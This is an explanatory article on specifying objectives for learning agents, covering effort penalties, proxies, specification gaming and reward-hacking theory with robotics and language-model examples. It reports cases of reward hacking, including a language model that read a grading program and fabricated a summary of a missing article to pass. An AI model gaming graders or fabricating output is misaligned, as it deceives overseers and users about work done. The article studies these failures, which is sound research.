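# Specifying goals for learning agents: why minimal-effort objectives can produce unexpected behaviour

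## What a learning agent is told and what it is meant to do

A learning agent is a system whose behaviour comes from training on a score. A designer decides how the score is calculated, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent until it scores well. Walking robots, game-playing programs and language models that search the web or write code can all learn this way. Designers often subtract a penalty for each step, joule or word of reasoning the agent uses, to discourage waste. Agents trained on such scores have sometimes quit early, stood still or skipped the work altogether.

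### How an agent learns from a score

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with this kind of training. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out its vocabulary in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. At every step the robot is in some *state*, which in the simplest version is whether its battery is high or low. The robot then takes an *action*, which can be searching for cans, waiting for someone to bring one, or (if the battery is low) going back to recharge. After each action the designer's scoring rule produces a number, the *reward*, which is 1 for each can, −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot, and otherwise 0. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state, such as searching when the battery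 is high and recharging when it is low. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network.

Training looks for the policy with the highest total reward, which may mean passing up a reward now. Searching finds more cans than waiting does, but it drains the battery, and one rescue wipes out the gain from three cans. The total is the *return*, and designers usually shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1:

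return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a can at the first step adds 1 to the return, while a can at the hundredth adds about 0.37. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Designers discount rewards partly because the total could otherwise be infinite in a task that never ends. In a task that ends, such as one run through a maze (an *episode*), the designer can set γ to 1 and add the rewards up. The choice of γ can change which behaviour scores best, and sometimes does when the reward includes a penalty for effort.

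Sutton and Barto insist that the reward should express what the designer wants done, without advice on how to do it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, for example, might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

### Three things that can come apart

The buyer of the can-collecting robot presumably wanted a tidy office, but the robot is scored on the number of cans it collects. It would therefore score very well if it tipped a recycling bin onto the floor and picked the cans up again. The number of cans is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants.

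Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, argue that the usual design of machine learning forces people to specify a proxy for what they want, and that good proxies get harder to find as tasks get more complex. Their example is a robot that moves a mug. The designer wants the mug in its new place within a certain time, with nothing broken. The formula the designer writes might encourage the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalise it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. The robot's behaviour may match neither the designer's intention nor the formula. The penalty for slowness in this formula is already an effort cost.

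Rudner and Toner's last level is the robot's observed behaviour. It also helps to ask what goal the behaviour fits, since several goals can produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained beside a bot that always did so. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept collecting negative rewards. The scoring rule was correct throughout. Shah and colleagues use "goal" to mean only a task that the agent's behaviour can be seen as carrying out well; they do not assume that the agent has a desire or any inner representation of the goal.

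The intended outcome, the objective as written and the goal that the trained agent ends up pursuing are separate. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two possible faults, a flawed specification and an unintended goal that happened to fit the training data. A penalty for effort can contribute to either, though a flawed specification is easier to spot by reading the objective.

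### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* occurs when an agent meets the objective as written but misses the intended outcome. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) set out this definition for the AI company DeepMind in *Specification gaming*. Many papers use the term "reward hacking" instead, and some of them use it only for what happens during training.

In a well-known early case, Popov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another, with 7.5 seconds per attempt (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, 2017). The agent learned nothing when it was rewarded only for a finished stack, because random movements almost never produce one. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as reaching the brick and lifting it. In one version, the lifting reward depended on the height of the red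 brick's bottom face. The agent flipped the brick over, which put the bottom face on top, and collected the reward without stacking anything. Popov and colleagues attributed this to a wrong reference point on the brick. In another version, the agent held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have stopped the lifting reward before the stacking reward arrived.

Neither failure needed a charge for effort. Flipping a brick is easier than stacking one, and the objective paid for the flip.

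Victoria Krakovna gathered the scattered early cases into one list in her 2018 post *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She used the term "specification gaming" only for clear hacks and left out solutions that were merely poor. This distinction is hard to apply to an agent that stands still, because it may have found the highest-scoring behaviour under a bad objective or may just have failed to learn.

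Krakovna and colleagues also expected the problem to grow, because a better algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. Later evidence from language models supports this. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models in eight settings, each with a loophole. In one, a model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty and the grading program only checks that every answer exists and has the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading program and made up a summary of the missing article. Every frontier model in the study exploited the loophole at least some of the time in a majority of the settings. In four pairs of open models, the version trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks did so 32% to 170% more often than its predecessor. Because every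 setting had a loophole built in, these rates are a poor guide to how often models cheat in ordinary use, but that does not affect the comparison within each pair.

### Adding a charge for effort

Most objectives with an effort cost have the same form:

score = task reward − λ × effort

The *task reward* is the part of the score given for completing the job. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much each unit of effort lowers the score. If a finished job earns 1 and λ is 0.01 per step, a hundred steps cancel the whole reward. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives this formula for language models that call outside tools such as search engines, where effort can mean the number of calls, the delay, the fees or the risk. At λ = 0, the score depends only on success. A large λ pushes the choice towards the option that takes the least effort, as *LIMBO* (2026) notes of its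 own controller for language-model agents.

Robotics researchers subtracted a penalty for effort from the task reward well before language model researchers did. In *Sim-to-Real* (2018), a four-legged robot's reward was the distance it ran minus 0.008 times the energy its motors used. *Sim-to-Real* left this weight untuned because learning worked across a wide range of values. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, a standard test in which a simulated robot learns to run, subtracts 0.1 times the squared size of each action from the reward for moving forward.

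People add the second term mostly to save resources. One of Sutton and Barto's exercises shows why the task reward may not be enough for that. A robot in a maze gets 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discount, so escaping in ten steps scores the same as escaping in ten thousand. Similarly, for language models that reason at length before they answer, *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that under the usual reward a correct answer gets the same score at 50 tokens (the word-pieces a model writes) as at 2,000. Tool calls use up resources even faster. The result of each call stays in the model's working text, and the model processes it again on every later turn, so one useless call increases the computation needed for the rest of the task, as *CARE-PO* (2026) observes.

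In robotics the aim is often smoother movement. Sutton and Barto suggest a small penalty for jerky motion in a robot arm that picks things up and puts them down, and *Co-design of Embodied Neural Intelligence via Constrained Evolution* (2022) penalises high torques at the joints for a similar reason. Low effort is a proxy here, because the designer wants movement that looks right or does not wear out the machine. Some people also hope that an agent that does little will be safer because it will disturb little, but this idea is much more contested for very capable agents.

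### Why effort cannot be the whole objective

Without a task reward, the score is −λ × effort, and effort cannot fall below zero.

The best possible score is therefore 0, and an agent that does nothing gets it.

This assumes that doing nothing carries no penalty. Some penalties keep accumulating while the agent is idle, such as a penalty for each second spent in a maze, and the agent can then reduce its total by finishing. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues, 2023) examines this case. It aims to make simulated pedestrians walk like people, who tend towards a speed of about 1.3 metres per second, close to the speed that uses the least energy over a given distance. The obvious reward is minus the energy used. In the paper's model, a person moving at speed v uses 2.23 + 1.26v² joules per second for each kilogram of body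 weight, so standing still uses 2.23 and walking at a comfortable speed uses about twice that. The penalty stops when the walker arrives. Walking ten metres at the comfortable speed uses as much energy as standing for about 15 seconds, so walking is the better choice if the time limit is longer than that and future rewards are not discounted.

Discounting can undo this. The agent uses the extra energy for walking immediately, while the saving from an early arrival comes late in the episode, where γ has shrunk it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues calculate that at a typical γ of around 0.99 the best speed can be zero, which means the highest-scoring pedestrian does not move. They fixed this by adding a reward for progress towards the destination, and minimising energy worked when that term was the right size.

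### Why a task reward does not settle the matter

Few designers leave out the task reward, but agents that have one still go wrong. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a walking robot received its task reward at the end of the episode, for having reached a target, and paid penalties throughout that were larger while it walked. It learned to wait until the last moment and then sprint. The task reward did get the robot to go for its target, but the researchers didn't want it to move that way and had to add a small penalty for waiting far from the target.

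*CARE-PO* reports a more extreme case from late 2026, in which a 27-billion-parameter language model training with a conventional efficiency reward collapsed partway through towards making no tool calls at all. A fairly large model can therefore collapse this way even when its training also rewards success. The result is one baseline in a paper that proposes a rival method, so it can't establish how common the collapse is.

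The question is why an effort penalty still causes trouble when the objective also rewards completing the task, and what a designer can do about it. Part of the answer lies in what the formula counts as effort, how large λ is, and whether the agent can earn the task reward without doing the task as intended. But some agents settle on easy behaviour for reasons outside the formula.

Kwiatkowski's pedestrians can fail in this way too. Suppose the time limit is long and walking to the destination is the best policy. At the start of training, the agent moves at random and hardly ever arrives, so it usually receives the full time penalty whether it moves or not, and moving adds a further penalty. Slowing down improves the score a little, so training gradually slows the agent until it stands still. It has reached a *local optimum*, a policy that scores higher than all similar policies but lower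 than a better one that training never reached.

Neural networks also tend towards simple solutions when they are trained without any penalty on effort or complexity. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Harshay Shah and colleagues (2020), who combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half of the combined image was enough to tell the two classes apart. The networks relied entirely on the digit, which was the easier half, and replacing the photograph with another did not change their answers. Larger networks did the same. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) explain this tendency as a trade-off between how complex a rule is and how well it predicts the data. On their account, a network abandons a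 simple shortcut only when there is enough data for a more complex rule's better predictions to outweigh its added complexity.

Setting λ to zero won't fix this kind of idleness, because it removes a penalty written into the objective but leaves the tendency towards easy solutions unchanged. A designer with an idle agent can start by calculating how the objective scores doing nothing and how it scores a policy that does the job. If doing nothing scores higher, the objective is wrong, and better training will only make the agent more reliably idle. If the working policy scores higher but the agent is still idle, the designer can look for the problem in the training.

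## Choosing what to count as effort

A designer needs a number for effort to compare the score of an idle agent with that of a working one. No instrument measures effort in general, so the designer counts something specific, such as steps, joules or tokens. That count is a proxy, as the number of cans was for a tidy office, and an agent can often reduce it without saving what the designer cares about.

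| What the designer counts | Formula for one attempt | What the designer hopes to save |
|---|---|---|
| Time steps | number of actions | time |
| Mechanical energy | sum of torque × joint speed × length of step | battery charge |
| Squared torque | sum of torque² over joints and steps | motor heat and wear |
| Computation | seconds of processor time, or number of operations | hardware time and electricity |
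| Tokens | number of tokens the model writes | computation and waiting time |
| Tool calls | number of calls | fees and delay |
| Money | sum of price × quantity | the budget |

### Time steps and computation

A penalty per step is the easiest to write, but it leaves out what happens within a step. A delivery robot penalised only for steps will score best if it drives at full speed and brakes hard, which drains the battery and may damage the parcel. It can also reduce its penalty by ending the attempt early, so the penalty's effect depends on which endings the task allows.

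The agent may even be able to change the length of a step. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve designs on computers. Unlike reinforcement learning, digital evolution copies and mutates candidates and keeps the ones that score best, but it finds loopholes in much the same way. In one anecdote, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved tiny bodies. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground, the simulator pushed them out again, and the robots drifted along on the energy this gave them. Cheney's team did not penalize steps, but in a simulator like this one, a penalty per step would have made tiny bodies score even better.

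Penalizing steps can also work well. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that followed a trail of nutrients and lost points for stepping off it. The organisms could not sense the end of the trail, so the researchers expected even the best ones to overshoot by a step. One organism evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end.

Processor time does not include the time a program spends waiting. Researchers once limited processor use for GenProg, which repairs programs by evolving their code, to prevent runaway computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever. These used no processor time while asleep, so they stayed within the limit, but they never returned a result. A second limit on elapsed time would have caught them.

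### Tokens, tool calls and money

A *length penalty* lowers a language model's reward for each token it writes. This saves computation, because the model runs once for every token it writes. The penalty doesn't count the tokens the model reads, and in agent work there may be far more of those. A model could therefore write less but use more computation, by loading a whole document when a short, precise search would have been enough. It could also shorten its output by skipping checks or using abbreviations that nobody else can follow.

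The number of tool calls doesn't measure how much work each call involves. One call might look up a date, and another might start a simulation that runs all night. An agent can put twenty searches into one script that counts as a single call, while the search engine does the same work as before. If the tool is itself a language model, the count also leaves out the work the agent hands over to it.

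Measuring effort in money puts different resources on one scale, and the designer can check the total against a bill. But a price is what a supplier charges, which may be very different from what the resource is worth to the designer or anyone else. Using a free public website adds nothing to the total, even if the agent's requests slow the site down for other people. The total also leaves out the user's time, so an agent that minimises only spending might choose the cheapest service and keep the user waiting until the next day, or ask the user for facts it could have looked up. Prices also change, and an agent that learned under last year's prices will keep economising on whatever was expensive then.

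A designer can penalize several of these at once, each with its own weight. This closes some of the gaps, but the designer then has to decide how many tokens a minute of the user's time is worth.

### Energy and torque

For robots, the choice is often between penalising mechanical energy and penalising torque, the turning force at a joint. The mechanical power at a joint is its torque times its speed of rotation. A robot holding a deep crouch exerts a lot of torque but does not move, so it expends no mechanical energy, although its motors draw current and heat up. A penalty on squared torque includes the effort of holding the crouch, and is roughly proportional to the heat produced in an electric motor. But the penalty for a given torque is the same whether the joint is still or spinning fast.

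Power and squared torque can rank the same movements in opposite order. A joint that holds still with a torque of 10 newton-metres has a power of 0 and a squared torque of 100. A joint that turns at 4 radians per second with a torque of 5 newton-metres has a power of 20 watts and a squared torque of 25.

When a motor brakes a moving joint, torque and speed point in opposite directions, so their product is negative. If the designer adds up these products, braking lowers the agent's measured effort as if the robot recovered all of that energy, which few robots do. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) penalises only positive work, the work that the motors put in. In its tests of walking forward on flat ground, adding this penalty substantially reduced energy use per distance at medium and high speeds.

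Energy per distance is usually a better guide than power alone. A robot that uses 60 watts at 1 metre per second spends 60 joules on each metre. If it slows to half that speed and uses 40 watts, its power is lower but each metre now costs 80 joules. Roboticists therefore compare gaits by their *cost of transport*:

cost of transport = average power ÷ (mass × gravity × speed)

*Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports this figure for several gaits of a four-legged robot. At 0.5 metres per second, trotting had a cost of 1.09 and pronking, in which all four feet leave the ground together, had a cost of 1.49. At 2 metres per second, pronking had the lower cost, at 1.08 compared with 1.16 for trotting.

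Every measure of motor energy leaves out energy from other sources, such as gravity. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them on their average speed over the ground for ten seconds. Lehman and colleagues recount that the creatures grew tall and rigid and used gravity to move by falling over, with some somersaulting to get further. A penalty on motor energy would have favoured falling even more. Sims fixed the problem by letting each body settle before the scoring began.

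### Two older cases

The measurement of effort can itself be faulty, as Robert Feldt's work on landing aircraft shows. In 1997 he used digital evolution to design a controller for the braking cable on an aircraft carrier. The controller adjusted the pressure on two drums attached to the cable, and it scored well if it stopped the aircraft with little force on the plane, the hook, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but evolution almost immediately produced controllers with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers.

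Feldt found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the physics simulator. The simulator stored force as a number of limited size, and values that were too large rolled over to zero. The controllers had produced a force large enough to wreck a real aircraft, and the simulator recorded it as zero. Lehman and colleagues list the case under simulator bugs. Force was a sensible quantity to minimise, but the code computed it incorrectly. Designers who penalise effort should therefore check how it is measured at extreme values, and treat a sudden reading near zero as a possible fault.

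The other case, a six-legged robot that walked on its elbows, is easy to mistake for the same kind of failure. Antoine Cully and colleagues (2015) wanted a robot that could keep walking after losing the use of a leg. They used a search algorithm to find many different gaits in simulation, which a damaged robot could then try. The algorithm grouped gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and looked for the fastest gait in each group. In one group, all six feet had to stay off the ground the whole time, and the team assumed that no gait could do this. The algorithm found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air.

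Lehman and colleagues rightly class walking on the elbows as a valid solution, because the team had asked for a variety of gaits. The team used foot contact to sort the gaits and did not penalise it. If an engineer had penalised foot contact to reduce wear on the feet, the same gait would have avoided the penalty entirely but worn out the elbows.

### An energy cost that worked

Some of the best evidence in favour of effort costs comes from walking robots. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained a simulated version of the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot of about 12 kilograms. At each step, its reward was roughly

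reward = 20 × target speed − 20 × |speed − target speed| − 0.04 × mechanical power

with further small penalties for drifting sideways and turning. The first term is a bonus for staying upright, which stops if the robot falls.

Fu and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to move at a target speed, using an objective that included an energy term but did not specify how it should move its legs. At 0.375 metres per second it learned to walk, at 0.9 it trotted, and at 1.5 it bounced, with all four feet off the ground for about half of each cycle. The real robot used the same patterns of footfall without further training. In a simulated walk, a conventional controller with preset footfalls used 87.0 units of energy per metre, and the learned policy used 30.7. At the highest speed, the conventional controller used 93.9 and the learned policy 90.7. When the researchers removed the energy term,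 every policy tapped its feet on the ground at high frequency, which could burn out a real robot's motors.

The measure worked partly because the movements the researchers wanted to avoid use a lot of energy. Other robotics teams had written separate penalties for torque, sudden changes in torque, foot slip, joint speed and large actions. All five quantities fell during training, although none was in the reward.

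The rest of the objective mattered too. When the robot stands still, the penalty for missing its target speed exactly cancels the bonus for staying upright, so its reward is about 0. When it walks at 0.375 metres per second, it gets 7.5 per step, minus an energy penalty of about 0.4 if the reported energy figures are in joules. The energy penalty was therefore large enough to affect how the robot walked but far too small to make standing still the better choice. Even so, the robot stood still for a period early in training.

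The energy term alone did not produce good gaits. On perfectly flat ground, all ten training runs ended in tilted, unstable gaits, so the researchers had to train on bumpy ground. When they trained one policy for all speeds from scratch, it learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted at high speeds where bouncing would have used less energy. They solved this by first having the policy imitate the three single-speed policies.

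Many robotics teams still use a mixture of stand-ins for energy. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, trained seven kinds of legged robot with existing reward functions, most of which penalise squared torque, squared joint acceleration and abrupt changes of action. On the Unitree G1 humanoid, high reward did not always mean natural movement. *ECO* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking, criticises using torque and acceleration as substitutes, because saving energy then often comes second to stability and other requirements. Some newer work penalises mechanical power directly, as Fu and colleagues did. In *LoComposition* (2026), a larger penalty of this kind reduced the cost of transport but also left the robot less able to cross difficult terrain, so the size of the penalty matters even when the measure is good.

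### How rarely a proxy is safe

Fu and colleagues could see that their measure had worked by watching the robot, but it would be better to know in advance that a proxy is safe whatever the agent learns. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when such a guarantee is possible. They call a proxy and the true reward *hackable* if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Otherwise they are *unhackable*, and a higher proxy score can never mean a worse result.

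One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy reward that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are together worth 2 to the owner.

An effort penalty can have the same effect. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point for each clean room and subtracts 0.7 for cleaning the attic, 0.5 for the bedroom and 0.1 for the kitchen, while the owner cares only about clean rooms. Cleaning the attic and bedroom scores 0.8 and cleaning only the kitchen scores 0.9, so the proxy ranks one clean room above two. Cleaning the whole house still gets the highest score, 1.7. The proxy would do harm only if training stopped before the robot learned to do that, for example if it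 had discovered only the other two policies.

So far the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues show that almost no proxies are safe once policies can involve chance. For example, the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom was safe before but is now hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 on average and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 but is worth 1.

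Their first theorem generalises this. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same expected return. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so for each reward function there is one direction of change in those frequencies that raises the return fastest. If that direction differs between the proxy and the true reward, some small change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. The theorem still holds for only the policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

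Under a second, more encouraging theorem, any finite list of policies has some unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward without ranking them all equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem also requires that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on a single line. It also extends the theory to agents that train in an inaccurate model of the world, as Feldt's controllers did. An inaccurate model will almost always reverse the order of some pair in a large set of policies, and for models there is no general guarantee even on a finite list.

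These theorems assume a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. The definition is also very strict, since any disagreement between the proxy and the true reward counts as hackability, however small it is and however unlikely the agent is to encounter the policies involved. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking.

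Later papers have tried to loosen the definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it too restrictive and counts hacking only when a proxy correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, but optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than that policy had. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the strict definition but applies it to only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under a repaired reward, and proves that this pair is safe under its assumptions. This seems the more useful direction for someone designing an effort cost, who mainly needs to know about the policies that training is likely to reach.

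### What happens to the things left out

The theorems on hackability don't show how bad the result can get. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows this for a simple model in which a person cares about several attributes of the world and a robot's objective includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so increasing one eventually means reducing another.

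One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but tells the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, and no value can fall below 0. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each.

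| Stage | Revenue + engagement (the proxy) | Diversity + well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Partway | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but the true value rises and then falls below where it started. If the optimisation converges, every attribute the objective leaves out ends up at its minimum, because while any of it remains, the system can trade a little more of it for a higher score.

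The main theorem gives three conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or bad, as happens, for instance, when each attribute brings diminishing benefits relative to the resources it uses. Second, at least one attribute outside the objective must be able to fall far enough. Third, the robot must keep optimising the same incomplete objective indefinitely. Real training runs stop, and in many tasks there is a limit to how bad things can get, so the theorem is best read as describing the direction in which optimisation pushes.

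*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, for a broad class of methods, the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy is optimised more strongly. If the true reward rises at first, it has at most one peak, and a designer who can measure it occasionally could stop there.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model applies closely to effort, because almost everything else a designer wants takes effort. If the objective counts only finished tasks and saved tokens, then checking the answer, explaining it clearly and noticing a problem elsewhere all use tokens and add nothing to the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the robot avoids this harm if it must leave unmentioned attributes unchanged, though they admit that this is hard to enforce when the list of attributes is long and unknown. Their other remedy is for a person to keep updating the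 objective so that it always mentions the attributes that currently matter most.

### The same problem with paid workers

Economists had reached a similar conclusion thirty years earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides attention among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Extra pay for one task draws attention away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, and a factory worker on piece rates may produce more goods of lower quality or neglect the machines. The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the incentive on the measurable one should be, and sometimes a fixed wage is best.

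Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI agents. They assume that an agent has a limited budget of effort, that quality has more dimensions than the evaluation covers, and that the evaluation has at least some influence on behaviour. They prove that under these conditions the agent puts too little effort into the dimensions the evaluation doesn't cover.

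Suppose quality has two equally important dimensions, each of which grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation measures only one. Splitting effort evenly gives the highest total quality. If the evaluation leads the agent to give the measured dimension twice as much weight, the agent spends 80% of its effort there and 20% on the other. Total quality falls by only about 5%, but the unmeasured dimension falls by more than a third.

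Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools and their pairs make 55 things to evaluate, and twenty tools and their pairs make 210. Their prediction depends on their assumption that a fixed share of the pairs matter, and on each dimension needing its own effort. If the same careful habit improves several dimensions at once, the loss should be smaller.

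The comparison with workers is limited because workers dislike effort whatever their employer does, while the designer of a learning agent chooses whether to penalize effort at all. That makes one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies easier to copy. They recommend putting the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another, with strong incentives only in the first. A designer could penalize token use on problems whose answers a program can check thoroughly, but not on open-ended work, where a shorter answer may be worse.

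## Setting the size of the cost and the ways a task can end

The weight λ affects how much effort the agent saves, and also which tasks it attempts at all. Suppose that declining a task scores 0 and attempting it takes a fixed number of steps. Attempting scores higher on average when

chance of success × reward > cost per step × number of steps

If success earns 1, the task takes 40 steps and each step costs 0.01, a full attempt costs 0.4. The best policy for this objective therefore abandons any such task when the agent's chance of success is below 40%. Doubling the cost per step raises this threshold to 80%.

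A step cost makes the agent give up the hardest tasks first, which can make it look better than it is. Suppose an agent faces five 40-step tasks with success chances of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. Without a cost, it attempts all five and completes 2.5 on average, a success rate of 50%. With a cost of 0.01 per step, it drops the last two and completes 2.1 on average, a success rate of 70% on the tasks it attempts. A designer who measures success only on attempted tasks would see an improvement.

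Dropping tasks that the agent often fails is sometimes correct. If 40 steps use up 40% of what the finished job is worth, an attempt with a 30% chance of success loses more than it gains on average. Dropping them becomes a problem when the designer chose the penalty of 0.01 per step for another reason, such as tidier behaviour. The calculation also treats the chance of success as fixed, but a learning agent improves with practice. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time today might reach 80% with more training, but it gets no practice on tasks it has learned to decline.

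A designer can set the cost per step by working backwards from the hardest task the agent should attempt. If the agent should spend up to 200 steps on a 5% chance of earning 1, the cost per step has to be below 0.05 ÷ 200, or 0.00025. The same calculation applies partway through a task, counting only the steps that remain. At a cost of 0.01 per step, an agent that has taken 30 of 40 steps should continue if its chance of success is just over 10%. But if it then discovers that it needs another 60 steps, it will quit unless its chance is above 60%.

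### From caution to giving up

Most tasks can be finished in more than one way, and the cost per step also affects which way the agent chooses. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) works through a well-known example, the small grid world from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, for a range of costs.

A robot starts in one corner of a grid with three rows and four columns. The opposite corner is an exit worth 1, and the square next to it in the same column is an exit worth −1. One inner square is a wall. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. A robot that hits a wall stays where it is. The robot gets the same reward for entering any non-exit square, and if that reward is negative, it acts as a cost per step.

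| Reward per ordinary square | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits forever |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Reach the good exit without any risk of the bad one |
| −0.04 | Take the safe route, accepting a small risk on a few squares |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the good exit, even past the bad one |
| Below −1.6284 | From most squares, head for the nearest exit, even the bad one |

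When the cost per step is close to zero, a robot next to the bad exit repeatedly drives into the wall on the side away from the exit until a slip carries it up or down to a safer square. At −0.04 per step this takes too long, so the robot moves on despite a 10% chance of slipping into the bad exit. With a larger cost, it also stops making detours. From the square in the starting row that is two squares from the start, it now cuts past the bad exit instead of turning back to the safe route.

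A rough calculation explains the last row. The bad exit is four moves from the start, and the good exit is five. If the robot never slipped, leaving by the bad exit would save one step and lose 2 points, so it would be the better choice only if the step cost were above 2. With slips, it becomes the better choice at a step cost of about 1.63.

Raising the cost here first makes the robot take more risks and then makes it give up. The best choice can also depend on a small difference in value. With a reward of −0.04 per step, Gao calculates that on the square where the robot must either turn back or cut through, the next square is worth 0.651 on average if it turns back and 0.632 if it cuts through. The gap is less than half the cost of one step, so an agent that has to estimate these values from experience could easily rank them in the wrong order.

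### Choosing a weight for a real robot

A walking robot can also save energy in small amounts, so its behaviour may change more gradually than the grid robot's. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot to follow speed commands and varied how heavily they penalised the power its motors lose to heat and friction. They tested the policies in simulation at a commanded speed of 1.5 metres per second.

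| Power weight | Average power (watts) | Velocity error (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 13.7 | 0.092 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.198 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 0.275 |

The first power savings add little tracking error. Raising the weight from 0 to 1 saves 4 watts and adds 0.013 to the velocity error. Raising it from 4 to 10 saves 2.5 watts and adds 0.053, more than six times as much error per watt. Aractingi and colleagues consider weights of 3 to 4 attractive because they save over 30% of the power with slightly worse tracking. They write that training fails at weights above 10, although they also list a result for 20.

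A table like this is probably the best way to choose a weight, because it shows the designer how much each saving reduces task performance, measured in the task's own units. It doesn't show what happens during training, though. The Solo12 robot could learn to stand still, because that reduces several of its penalties at once.

The task reward made standing still more attractive by giving partial credit for it. The reward was proportional to e^(−error²), where the error is the difference between the commanded and actual velocity. If the command is 1.5 metres per second, a motionless robot gets about 11% of the full task reward. If the command is 0.5 metres per second, it gets 78%, so walking can add at most 22%, and the penalties for walking must be smaller than that for walking to be worthwhile. The break-even calculation should therefore use the difference between the reward for working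 and the reward for idling.

Aractingi and colleagues solved the problem by multiplying all the penalties by a factor that rose slowly from 0 to 1 during training. The robot first learned to follow commands in any way it could, and only then to do so efficiently. Without this schedule, it learned more slowly, the results varied more between runs, and the final reward was lower.

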